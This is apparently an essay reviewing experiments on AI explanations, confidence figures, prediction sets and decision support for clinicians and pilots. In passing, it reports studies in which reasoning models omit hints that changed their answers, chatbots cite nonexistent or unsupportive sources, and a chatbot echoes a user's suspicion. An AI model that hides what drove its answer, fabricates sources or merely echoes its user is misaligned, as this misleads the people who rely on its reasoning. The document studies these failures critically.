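Fok and Weld give two reasons why explanations rarely improve decisions by exposing bad reasoning, as many people hope they will. First, an AI often makes a mistake for a reason that looks sensible. For example, it may call a film review positive and highlight the writer's praise for the special effects, although the review ends in disappointment. Second, an AI can be right for a bad reason. A physician who sees an AI diagnose lung cancer from a mark outside the lung should be suspicious, but the patient may still have cancer. If she rejects the AI's reasoning, she has to read the scan from the beginning, so she has saved no time.

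Even in a maze, an explanation doesn't always let users verify the AI's answer. If the suggested path crosses a wall, that path fails, but another path might reach the same exit. If the question were which of three exits was nearest, a correct path to one of them would prove very little. Fok and Weld expect that users would need to see the shortest path to all three. Similarly, a physician who asks which of three treatments is best can't verify the answer from an argument for one of them, however good the argument is.

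When an AI predicts a future event, such as a patient developing sepsis next week, an explanation can expose a mistake in the patient's chart, like a mistyped lactate value, but it can't verify the prediction because the outcome hasn't happened yet.

### Clinicians with a biased model

Physicians know far more about their work than members of the public know about apartment prices, so they might be better at using an imperfect explanation. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this with 457 American hospital clinicians, who read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a model with ordinary accuracy, and others came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the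 clinicians also saw explanations, which were images marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

| What clinicians saw | Change from their 73.0% accuracy without AI |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The biased model did much more harm than the ordinary one did good, and explanations reduced that harm by only about two points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the explanations may have offered some protection, but they can't have come close to undoing the damage. The clinicians were reading descriptions of patients. They might have been more careful at the bedside, where they would have had more information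 but less time.

Fok and Weld would predict this result. A marked X-ray may give a clinician reason to distrust the model, but it doesn't show her whether the patient has pneumonia. Their 29 tasks also include one on treating sepsis, where clinicians and AI together did not outperform the better of the two alone, even with an explanation of the important features.

### What the average over many experiments hides

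The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which Hattab cites, combines 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

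This is good evidence that adding explanations does not usually help, but it is weaker evidence against Fok and Weld's condition, because the average combines any explanations that work as proof with the much more common ones that list features. It also compares experiments that differ in many other ways, such as the task and how good the AI was. A more direct test is an experiment that gives only some participants an explanation and keeps everything else the same.

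### Answers from language models

Chatbots usually explain their answers by default. For example, a chatbot asked whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado will usually follow its answer with a paragraph of supporting detail. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) think this is probably because developers train these systems on people's preferences, and people prefer longer answers.

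The researchers first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Participants looked for sources and became suspicious when the chatbot contradicted itself. The researchers then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web. Each participant saw right and wrong answers, with and without an explanation, and with and without links to sources.

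Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong, as Bansal and colleagues had found with much simpler AI. Links to sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, though they increased acceptance of right answers less than explanations did.

Sources fit the verification condition well. A user who follows a link to the Colorado law can check the chatbot's answer against it, while a paragraph of explanation gives her only more of the chatbot's own claims. But she has to follow the link, and Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people rarely did. Participants in their own experiment were more confident in their answers when sources were present. If someone only glances at the links and takes them as a sign of quality, the links could have the same effect as an explanation. Chatbots also cite pages that don't support their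 claims, and sometimes pages that don't exist.

People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself. This is the one kind of error that a reader can find without knowing anything about the subject. The evidence here is thinner, because only three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contained a contradiction, and these had arisen naturally, so they may have differed from the other nine in other ways. Relying on contradictions as a warning would also be risky, because a better model will presumably contradict itself less often, and its explanations of wrong answers will then read just like its explanations of correct ones.

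### Whether displayed reasoning is the real reasoning

Explanations of this kind differ from what XAI researchers normally mean by the term because, as Kim and colleagues point out, they argue for the answer and need not describe how the model arrived at it. Many newer language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which seems to solve this problem by letting the user read the process.

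In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this at the AI company Anthropic. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, someone reading the reasoning would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may mention such hints more or less often.

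Fok and Weld argued, before such models existed, that for a single decision it matters less whether an explanation is faithful than whether the user can verify the answer with it. If a line through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the route is correct whether the AI found it by searching or by luck. Similarly, people often reach an answer by intuition and then construct an argument for it, and the argument can still be sound. A complete list of a large model's weights, on the other hand, would be perfectly faithful but wouldn't help anyone make a decision.

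An explanation doesn't need to reflect how the AI reached its answer if the user can fully verify that answer, but often the user can't. Suppose a physician asks a chatbot about a rash and mentions that she suspects an allergy to an antibiotic. The chatbot agrees and gives three textbook reasons. If she can check these against the rash and the date of the first dose, and they settle the matter, it makes no difference whether they were the chatbot's actual reasons. If they leave it open, she may take the chatbot's agreement as a second opinion. If the chatbot agreed mainly because she had mentioned her suspicion, it is only repeating her own opinion, and the displayed reasoning may not show this. Faithfulness therefore matters most when the user can't verify the answer and has to judge how much weight to give the AI's opinion.

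It also matters for people who work with a model for a long time. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help a user learn what a system is good at.

### Whether the explanations were just bad

A supporter of explanation can reply that most of these experiments tested poor explanations, and that explanation shouldn't be judged by its worst examples. There is good evidence that poor explanations are common. Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, asked 194 graduate students to write explanations for a device that checks eye photographs for damage caused by diabetes. Nurses or volunteers would use the device, and patients would receive the results. Most of the students had worked or interned in data science, and all had attended lectures on explainable AI.

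Almost all of them illustrated individual results with an image that marked parts of the eye, and nearly half the time they didn't say what the marks meant. One printed the importance of every pixel in the top row of the photograph as a list of numbers. The researchers judged that 88% of the explanations required knowledge of machine learning, which few nurses or patients have.

Rules on transparency made little difference. In the first experiment, the students received a transparency policy, either a single sentence or a detailed list, and assessed their own compliance. Which version they received hardly mattered. When the researchers graded compliance in the second experiment, more students followed the policy's instructions, such as describing the limits of the device, but their explanations were still about as hard for nurses and patients to understand. Under the policy, explanations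 were supposed to be readable by a 13-year-old, but across both experiments only four explanations of individual results met that standard. This suggests that the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act may not produce useful explanations unless developers get further help.

The students were doing homework, without a designer or a nurse to consult, and the researchers judged the explanations themselves instead of testing them with nurses and patients. A company with a large budget might produce better explanations. But based on the study, it is likely that many explanations in real products are bad and that ordinary developers won't improve them just because a rule requires it.

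This objection is weaker against the other experiments, whose explanations researchers had designed with care. Bansal and colleagues anticipated it and replaced the AI's highlights on reviews with phrases that one of them had picked by hand, but accuracy didn't improve significantly. Understanding the model of apartment prices took only multiplication and addition. The written directions through the maze were complete and correct, but they failed because people found them tedious to follow. If these explanations were bad, it was because they didn't make the AI's answers easier to check, which is Fok and Weld's point.

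A clear explanation may also not help users find errors. Nahar and colleagues praise one that told a patient in plain words that his scan showed a serious condition that could lead to blindness, and urged him to see a specialist quickly. He could understand this and act on it, but if the model had misread the scan, the message would have been just as clear, and he could not have known it was wrong. The specialist would have found the mistake by examining his eye.

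They also praise a few handbooks for nurses that gave the model's rates of missed cases and false alarms and named the patient groups for whom it was less accurate. A nurse with such a handbook could refer a patient from one of these groups to a specialist even when the device found nothing wrong. She would be acting on the device's record of errors, without needing to know why it had cleared this patient.

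## Whether showing uncertainty works better than explaining

If a physician doesn't know whether a sepsis warning is true, the most direct remedy is to tell her how likely it is to be true. In 2021 Zhang and Hußmann called displays of a model's confidence "highly effective" in bringing users' trust to the right level, and said that explanations had no significant effect. They defined the right level as following the model whenever it is correct and rejecting it whenever it is wrong. The two experiments they cited don't show that confidence displays achieve this.

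### Guessing incomes with a confidence figure

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to judge from American census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about the person, such as age and occupation, each with a number showing how many people in ten with that characteristic earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases they judged 40 more, giving their own answer first and then choosing between it and the AI's. They earned five cents for each correct final answer and lost two for each wrong one. Half the participants also saw the model's confidence, expressed as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people.

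The researchers measured trust by how often participants switched to the AI's answer. Without the confidence figure, participants switched about equally often whether the model's confidence was near certainty or near chance. Showing the figure made them switch more often when confidence was above 80%, but made little difference at lower levels. The figure therefore encouraged people to follow high-confidence answers, but did much less to make them overrule low-confidence ones.

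Participants' final answers did not become significantly more accurate. This is a problem for Zhang and Hußmann because there were only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong answer from the AI meant choosing the right one. Participants who got better at following the AI when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong would therefore have become more accurate. The participants' trust matched the model's confidence better, but there is no sign that they got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

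There is even less evidence about explanations. Nine other people did the task with bars showing how much each fact had raised or lowered the prediction. The researchers thought that in doubtful cases no bar might stand out, which could warn people not to trust the prediction. But these participants switched to the AI's answer about equally often at all confidence levels, and significantly less often than nine comparable people who had seen the confidence figure. Nine people are too few to show that explanations have no effect.

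The other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, doesn't show how much a confidence figure helps, because everyone who saw the AI's answer also saw its confidence. People judged beer reviews more accurately with both than without any help, but the answer by itself might have helped them just as much. The experiment is still good evidence that explanations add little to a confidence figure.

### When knowing the odds changes nothing

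Zhang, Liao and Bellamy suspect that showing the model's confidence failed to improve decisions because the same cases were hard for people and the model. Working alone, participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. The model was more accurate at every level of its confidence, so participants had no better predictions to substitute when its confidence was low. They usually already agreed with its high-confidence predictions.

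Suppose an AI is right about 90 of 100 clear cases and 60 of 100 doubtful ones, while a physician working alone is right about 80 and 55. She does best by following the AI every time, which gets 150 of the 200 cases right. If she decides the doubtful cases herself, the total falls to 145. A colleague who is right about 75 of the doubtful cases would reach 165 by deciding those cases herself. Both physicians see the same perfectly calibrated confidence figures from the AI, but only the colleague can use them to improve her decisions.

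A confidence figure is therefore most useful to someone who knows things the model doesn't. The researchers tried to give half the participants this advantage by hiding marital status from the model and telling them it was hidden. This made no significant difference, perhaps because the model was almost as accurate without marital status (83% versus 84%).

Both experiments used members of the public who did the tasks online. A physician who has examined the patient may have a much bigger advantage over a model that sees only the chart, so a confidence figure might help her more than it helped the participants. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's explanation predicts this, but only a trial with clinicians could confirm it.

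She would also have to judge her own chances correctly. In the experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. After they saw its answer, their accuracy rose, but only to 49.8%. For each extra point of confidence they had reported beforehand, the odds that they would adopt an answer contradicting theirs fell by about 42%. After they then saw an explanation, their accuracy was 48.8%. Many would presumably have done better by copying the AI, but knowing its past accuracy was not enough to persuade them to.

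### Errors made with high confidence

A neural network that chooses among several answers first gives each one a raw score. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where *z*ᵢ is the score of answer *i*. If the scores are 4, 2 and 1, the first answer gets 84%. If they are 8, 4 and 2, it gets 98%. The order of the answers is the same, and nothing in the formula makes either figure match how often the model is right. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, add that too little data or a biased dataset can make such figures unreliable.

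Developers can correct the figures by comparing them with results on cases whose answers they know. One simple method is to divide all the scores by the same number. Dividing 8, 4 and 2 by two, for example, brings the 98% back down to 84%. Bansal and colleagues had to recalibrate their review models, using a different method, before showing participants the confidence figures.

A calibrated model still makes confident errors. If it gives 1,000 outputs a confidence of 98%, about 20 of them are wrong, and they look the same on the screen as the other 980. These are also the errors a busy user is least likely to look for. In each of Bansal and colleagues' two review tasks, the AI misjudged eight of 50 reviews, and seven of those eight were among the 25 on which it was less confident. Someone who checked only those 25 could have caught the seven mistakes but would have had no warning of the eighth.

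Some participants did work roughly this way. Of the 90 who mentioned using the confidence figure, about a quarter described a cut-off below which they tended to distrust the AI. It was usually between 80% and 100%, though it could be as low as 65%. Such a rule depends on the figures being accurate. If a hospital changes its scanner and the model starts reporting 95% confidence in outputs that are right 80% of the time, a physician with a 90% cut-off will stop checking those outputs, even though their accuracy is below her cut-off.

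### Following a number that is wrong

Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and displays the same confidence in every case. A user who trusts the displayed figure follows the AI if the figure is higher than her own accuracy, and otherwise keeps her own answer. The table shows how often two such users are right.

| AI's stated confidence | AI's actual accuracy | User who is right 65% of the time alone | User who is right 75% of the time alone |
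| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 70% | Keeps her answer: 65% | Keeps her answer: 75% |
| 70% | 70% | Follows the AI: 70% | Keeps her answer: 75% |
| 80% | 70% | Follows the AI: 70% | Follows the AI: 70% |

An AI that shows too high a confidence figure harms experts more than novices, because experts give up their own better judgement for a worse one. Novices are harmed when the figure is too low, because they reject help they need.

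Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the same three levels in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's confidence varied between photographs, but averaged 60%, 70% or 80% depending on the group. Participants practised on ten photographs without learning the right answers, then judged 30 more.

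Few noticed anything wrong with the figures. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised the problem, and most of the others thought the confidence was about right. The AI's advice raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points in the group with the calibrated AI, but by only 7.2 with the overconfident AI and 6.5 with the underconfident one. (Li and colleagues call an AI calibrated if its average confidence equals its accuracy, which is looser than the usual definition.)

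A second experiment, with another 126 participants, tested whether a warning would help. The researchers told participants at the start whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave them the right answers during practice. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. Participants with the overconfident AI accepted fewer of its mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers, and their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, not significantly different from the 7.2 without a warning. They also came to think that the AI was worse at recognising cities, although its accuracy had not changed. They could instead have subtracted ten points from each confidence figure and kept following the AI.

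So a hospital can't make up for a badly calibrated figure by adding a warning. It also can't simply adopt a figure that worked elsewhere, because the same score can mean different things in different hospitals, as the sepsis model's scores did in Michigan and Georgia.

### How a prediction set works

A system can also express uncertainty by giving a list of possible answers, called a prediction set, instead of one answer with a confidence figure. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the right answer at a rate the developer chooses, such as 90%. It works with any model, however opaque, even if the model's confidence figures are badly calibrated.

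Take one of Hullman and colleagues' examples, a doctor who assesses photographs of skin conditions over the internet. The developers proceed as follows:

1. They collect *n* photographs with known diagnoses that the model hasn't trained on.
2. For each photograph, they compute 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high result means that the model gave the truth little weight.
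3. They sort the results from lowest to highest. If α is the error rate they will accept, the threshold is the result in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new patient, they list every diagnosis for which 1 minus the model's probability is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 photographs and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th result. If that result is 0.85, the list will include every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 15%. If a patient's photograph gets 60% for eczema, 25% for psoriasis, 10% for melanoma and 5% for a fungal infection, the doctor sees "eczema, psoriasis".

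The guarantee rests on the new patient coming from the same population as the other 99. If he does, the result for his true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. In at least 90 of those places, it is no higher than the threshold, so his true diagnosis is on the list. The argument fails if new patients differ systematically from the old ones, for instance because they were photographed with a different camera.

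The 90% is an average over patients. Suppose that of 1,000 patients, 800 have light skin and their lists contain the right diagnosis 95% of the time, while 200 have dark skin and theirs contain it 70% of the time. Overall, 900 lists (760 plus 140) contain the right diagnosis, but a doctor who thinks a dark-skinned patient's list is 90% certain to include his condition overestimates the chance by 20 percentage points. Hullman and colleagues found researchers making a similar mistake when they described these sets as "personalized". No method can guarantee the rate for each individual without further assumptions about the data. Developers can aim for it within groups they choose in advance, but they need more data.

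In the example, the list also leaves out melanoma, the one diagnosis that could kill the patient. The method treats this omission the same as leaving out a harmless rash, and the doctor can't see that the model gave melanoma a 10% probability or that it gave eczema a much higher probability than psoriasis. If the probabilities were well calibrated, she would be better off with all four numbers, because she could refer the patient to a specialist on a one-in-ten chance of cancer. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that prediction sets are ideal for someone who wants to make the worst possible outcome as good as it can be. Not every doctor wants that, since it could mean sending nearly everyone to a specialist.

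### What people did with the lists

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 people. The three tasks were to name an everyday object in a photo taken from an awkward angle and shown for about a fifth of a second, to identify the emotion in a Reddit comment, and to say what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. In each task, some participants had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal set, a list of answers that was short when the model's uncertainty was low and longer when it was high. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer about equally often.

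In all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed lists of three, and more accurate than people with no help. On the Reddit comments, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed lists. Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single answer. They didn't make people consistently faster.

This trial is better evidence that showing uncertainty improves decisions than either experiment Zhang and Hußmann cited. But part of the benefit may come from the lists being shorter. They averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers, and the researchers credit both the length and the information about uncertainty. Nobody in the trial saw a confidence figure or an explanation, so we can't tell from it whether a list works better than either.

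The model's own first choice was right for 67.2% of the Reddit comments, compared with 59.1% for people who had its help. It was also more accurate than they were on the names in Wikipedia. People did better than the model only on the objects. A hospital that found the same pattern would have to ask whether its physicians should choose from the list at all. The sets could also pass on the model's weaknesses. For a few objects that the model often misidentified, such as batteries and bandages, people with sets tended to do worse than people without help.

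### Language models' expressions of uncertainty

A chatbot's user has to judge from the wording how far to believe an answer, because the chatbot normally gives her neither a probability nor a list. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the probabilities that three language models computed internally for their answers with the probabilities people assigned after reading those answers. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice questions on academic subjects or trivia.

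The first experiment used the models' ordinary explanations. When the researchers compared a right answer with a wrong one, the model's internal probability was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right answer only about 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also thought the models were considerably more accurate than they were. The explanations therefore conveyed very little of the models' information about which answers were doubtful.

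In the second experiment, the researchers instructed the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of an answer, regardless of the internal probability. Some answers came with a long explanation, some with a short one, and some with only the statement of confidence. Participants' estimates rose with both the stated confidence and the length of the explanation, even though long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The effect didn't require very long explanations. GPT-3.5's typical long explanation of a multiple-choice answer had 115 words, fewer than many chatbot answers, and its typical short one had 34.

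To estimate what would happen if chatbots always expressed doubt when it was warranted, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability. Participants' estimates became better calibrated, and they were better at telling which answers were right. Yet their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, since recognising a doubtful answer didn't mean they knew a better one. Across those experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right about 39% of the same questions.

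The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may be better at expressing uncertainty in words. The effect of length is less likely to be out of date, because it concerns readers rather than models. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the explanations sounded more certain than the models' internal probabilities warranted. One is that training on people's preferences favours long answers, as Kim and colleagues also thought. The other is that a model produces text one piece at a time, so once it has written an answer, it may continue with whatever best supports that answer. If so, asking a chatbot to explain its answer could make its uncertainty harder to see.

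### Confidence as a kind of transparency

A confidence figure gives the user a little information about how the system reached its output, since it shows how far the chosen answer was ahead of the others. It is therefore a form of transparency, and Hullman even counts it as a form of explanation. When Zhang and Hußmann cite the success of confidence displays to show that opacity is not the root problem, they rely on evidence that one kind of transparency works better than another.

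Someone who thinks users need transparency can accept all these experimental results and ask for calibrated figures. The two sides would then disagree about which information to provide. Rudin would still object that a judge who sees "72% likely to reoffend" doesn't know whether the figure accounts for the seriousness of the crime. Zhang and Hußmann say only that confidence scores might be a workable method in specific situations, so they could agree with her about that judge.

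An accurate account of a model's reasons also requires access to the model, whereas a hospital can check a confidence figure by comparing it with what happened to its own patients, even if the system is proprietary and its maker reveals nothing else. But this check covers only the outcomes the hospital records, so it would not have caught the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma.

### What a number leaves out

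If a sepsis warning has 60% confidence, the physician knows that it may well be false. But if someone mistyped the lactate value, she can't tell that from the confidence figure, so she can't correct the chart and get a better prediction. In Zhang, Hußmann and Liu's terms, the figure helps with detectability but not correctability.

A single uncertainty figure for a whole output doesn't show where an error is. This hardly matters when there are only two possible answers, because rejecting one means choosing the other. It matters more when an output has many parts. A translator who learns that a page is 70% likely to be free of errors has to reread the whole page, but if the program marked the one uncertain phrase, she could go straight to it. Uncertainty figures for each part of an output would show users where to look, but not what is wrong.

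Bansal and colleagues tried to combine showing uncertainty with explaining. When their AI's confidence was low, it showed arguments for its second choice as well as its first. Participants became less likely to agree with it in those cases, as intended, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate than with the confidence figure alone. The researchers suggest that participants who doubted the AI still had to solve the problem, and that the second argument may not have helped them do that. The participants who recognised a chatbot's doubtful answers also still had to work out the answers themselves.

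These participants had to pick an answer on the spot, but a physician can usually order another test, wait an hour or ask a colleague. Hullman and colleagues mention that a doctor who sees that a diagnosis is ambiguous may decide to gather more evidence. Suppose a radiology department has 200 scans and time for a second reading of 100. The AI is well calibrated, and its confidence is 95% for half of the scans and 60% for the other half. Second readings of the less certain half would include about 40 of the AI's errors, while a random selection of 100 would include about 22. The department doesn't need to know why the AI was unsure, because the second radiologist will look at the scans themselves.

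## Whether users decide better when AI supports their own reasoning

A radiologist can ask a colleague to reread a doubtful scan, but pilots who can't reach their destination have to choose another airport, or divert, before the fuel runs out. On Hapag-Lloyd Flight 3378 from Crete to Hanover, the landing gear did not fully retract, so the aircraft burned more fuel than planned. The captain passed up nearby Zagreb and tried for Vienna, probably because it suited the airline better. The fuel ran out, and the aircraft crash-landed short of the runway.

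Zhang and Hußmann argued in 2021 that AI should help with the steps of a decision instead of proposing a finished one. Zhang and colleagues later used flight diversions to test this idea.

### Eight pilots and two prototypes

For *Resilience Through Appropriation* (2023), Zhang, Storath and colleagues interviewed eight experienced pilots, seven from German airlines and one fighter pilot who also tests passenger aircraft. Each described a difficult diversion and then watched a demonstration of two prototypes in a scenario where a passenger was having a heart attack.

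With the first prototype, the pilot sets criteria such as flight time, runway length and distance to a hospital, and the system ranks the nearby airports. The second lists the airports throughout the flight without ever ranking them, and flags possible problems, such as a storm on the route. In an emergency, the pilot enters its type and the system adjusts the flags to suit it. For a heart attack, the system might warn that an airport's rescue helicopter will probably be unavailable.

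The pilots said they would not trust such a system blindly. Six would double-check it, and five would make their own decision before consulting it. But when the researchers asked them to imagine that the system didn't know about a no-fly zone around the airport that looked best, they disliked the idea of having to watch for such gaps. One asked whether this would be necessary "every single time", and another said it would take more effort than making the decision alone. Seven of the eight would use the system only if they could rely on it.

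The researchers explain this apparent contradiction with the idea of appropriation, adapting a tool to one's own purposes, including ones its designers didn't foresee. A pilot who has already chosen an airport can glance at the ranking to see whether she has forgotten something, as she might ask a co-pilot, and she can benefit from it without auditing it. This is plausible, but a simpler reading of the demand for reliability is that the pilots may want engineers to settle whether the system is good enough before takeoff, much as Durán and Jongsma would.

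Five pilots preferred the prototype that ranked airports, and two preferred the one that gave hints. The researchers attributed this mainly to the ranking prototype's tidier screen and to the ranking itself, which made good options easy to see. Four pilots said they noticed no big difference in what the two prototypes could do. None of the pilots had used either one, so their preferences are weak evidence of which would help them more.

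### Four versions in a flight simulator

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, built working versions and tried them on 32 professional pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator. All the versions ran on a tablet and showed a table of nearby airports with their runways, weather, flight time and remaining fuel. Each group of eight pilots used one version:

- Recommendations: in an emergency, the system sorted the airports and recommended up to three. Colours marked the criteria that an airport barely met or failed, and pilots could edit the criteria.
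- Hints: the colours appeared during normal flight too and adjusted to the emergency, but the system never recommended an airport.
- Both: pilots had hints during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.
- No AI: pilots had only the table, and only in an emergency.

The "AI" was a formula that the researchers had tuned by hand. It gave each airport the score

Σ *w*ⱼ*s*ⱼ,

where *s*ⱼ measures how well the airport meets criterion *j* and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that criterion. Failing a criterion cost an airport more than exceeding it earned. The researchers argue that, with so many criteria, pilots would find it as hard to see why one airport beat another as they would with a neural network.

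Every pilot faced the same three emergencies in the same order. In the first, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose Paris Charles de Gaulle, as the system recommended. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the system recommended Casablanca, the nearest airport. The researchers expected pilots to resist this recommendation because four pilots they had consulted beforehand wanted to stay in Europe. But 31 of the 32 chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight without AI. Neither emergency therefore shows that the AI changed anyone's decision.

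### The airport that filled up

In the third emergency, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. But many other aircraft bound for Hamburg would also divert there, and in the real incident behind the scenario, Hanover ran out of room.

The system had no information about traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it used only the information in the table. Any pilot who asked about traffic learned that Hanover was already running out of capacity. The researchers counted it as overreliance if a pilot chose Hanover without considering traffic.

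| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Hints | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The pilots without AI made the mistake least often. The difference between them and the pilots with recommendations is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02 in a one-sided test). The increases with the other two versions were not statistically significant, but with only eight pilots per group, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

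The researchers tested each AI version only against the version without AI. Applying the same test to recommendations and hints, six pilots against four, gives p = 0.30. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large in favour of hints would still occur by chance about three times in ten. The study is good evidence that a recommendation can mislead professionals, but weak evidence that hints mislead them less.

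The right-hand column is even less favourable to hints. Two pilots without AI and one with hints avoided Hanover for other reasons, such as Berlin being closer. Only three pilots with hints thought of the traffic, compared with two of those given recommendations. On this measure, the combined version did as well as no AI.

The hints could also be wrong, just as recommendations can, and they influenced even pilots who knew better. The system marked slightly wet runways in red at Berlin and some other airports. Pilots without AI hardly mentioned the wet runways. Many of those with AI knew the runways were safe but still found the red hard to ignore, and one said it had drawn attention towards Hanover.

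A confidence figure would probably not have helped, because the system would have calculated it from the same table, in which Hanover looked good. Six of the eight pilots with recommendations didn't think of traffic, even though they knew the system's limits. The two who did had ignored the recommendations and generated their own options. This fits the argument for forward reasoning, though pilots who ignore recommendations may simply be more careful in general.

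Whether recommendations would make diversions worse overall depends on how often the system has such a blind spot. Suppose the blind spot affects 5 of every 100 diversions, and recommendations raise the share of poor decisions in those cases from one in eight to six in eight, as they did in the simulator study. Recommendations would then cause about three extra poor decisions per 100 diversions. They would still be worth having if they prevented more than three in the other 95, perhaps by pointing a hurried pilot to a suitable airport she didn't know. The study had no scenario in which the AI could save pilots from a likely mistake, so it measures the harm better than the benefit.

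There are other reasons for caution. The researchers had already argued for this kind of support, and they tested their own design on scenarios they wrote themselves. Each pilot worked alone, while an airliner has a second pilot who might have thought of the traffic. The version without AI was also better than what pilots have today, because its well-designed table gathered information they normally collect from several sources, and this partly explains its good result.

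### How long the pilots took

After the engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided an average of 85 seconds faster than those with only the table, those with hints 99 seconds faster, and those with both 119 seconds faster, although the difference for recommendations alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.066). After the heart attack, pilots with both kinds of support were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.073). The closure of Hamburg involved no time pressure, and the versions made no clear difference.

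Recommendations were no faster than hints, even though they leave pilots less to work out. Zhang and colleagues think that checking the recommendation took up the time it had saved. In the heart attack scenario, pilots who had only recommendations tended to start from Casablanca and look for objections. Six of the eight pilots with both kinds of support already had an airport in mind when the recommendation appeared, and used the recommendation to confirm their choice.

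Timing started only when the pilot called up the system or switched it to emergency mode, so it left out the time spent preparing with the hints. That is reasonable for pilots, who plan for emergencies during quiet parts of the flight anyway, but a physician meeting a new patient has no such quiet period. Even the pilots lost some of the advantage when they had to spend several minutes dealing with the failed engine, because by then the aircraft had moved so far that they had to reconsider their options.

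### What the pilots asked about the system

Thirty of the 32 pilots said the most useful thing about the system was seeing so much information at a glance, which even the version without AI allowed. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or wanted them, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. All the pilots accepted the hints, though seven stressed that the highlights had to make sense.

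Only three pilots wondered why the system had recommended a particular airport, and four wanted to know how it weighted the criteria. Seventeen asked what exactly it took into account. Some wanted to know, for example, whether the fuel remaining on arrival included the final reserve. Even if the figure is correct, a pilot can't use it without knowing this. Suppose the table shows 50 minutes of fuel at Hanover and she must keep 30 minutes in reserve. She can wait 20 minutes for permission to land if the figure includes the reserve, and 50 if it doesn't.

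In recommendation-centric support, transparency is meant to help the user decide whether to trust an output. The researchers concluded that in what they call process-oriented support, it should instead show her whether the output fits what she is trying to do, and that she needs controls to adjust it if it doesn't. Some pilots already used the controls this way when the system didn't recommend their favourite airport, relaxing criteria they considered unimportant to see whether the airport would move up. One pilot reconsidered when nothing he changed got his airport recommended.

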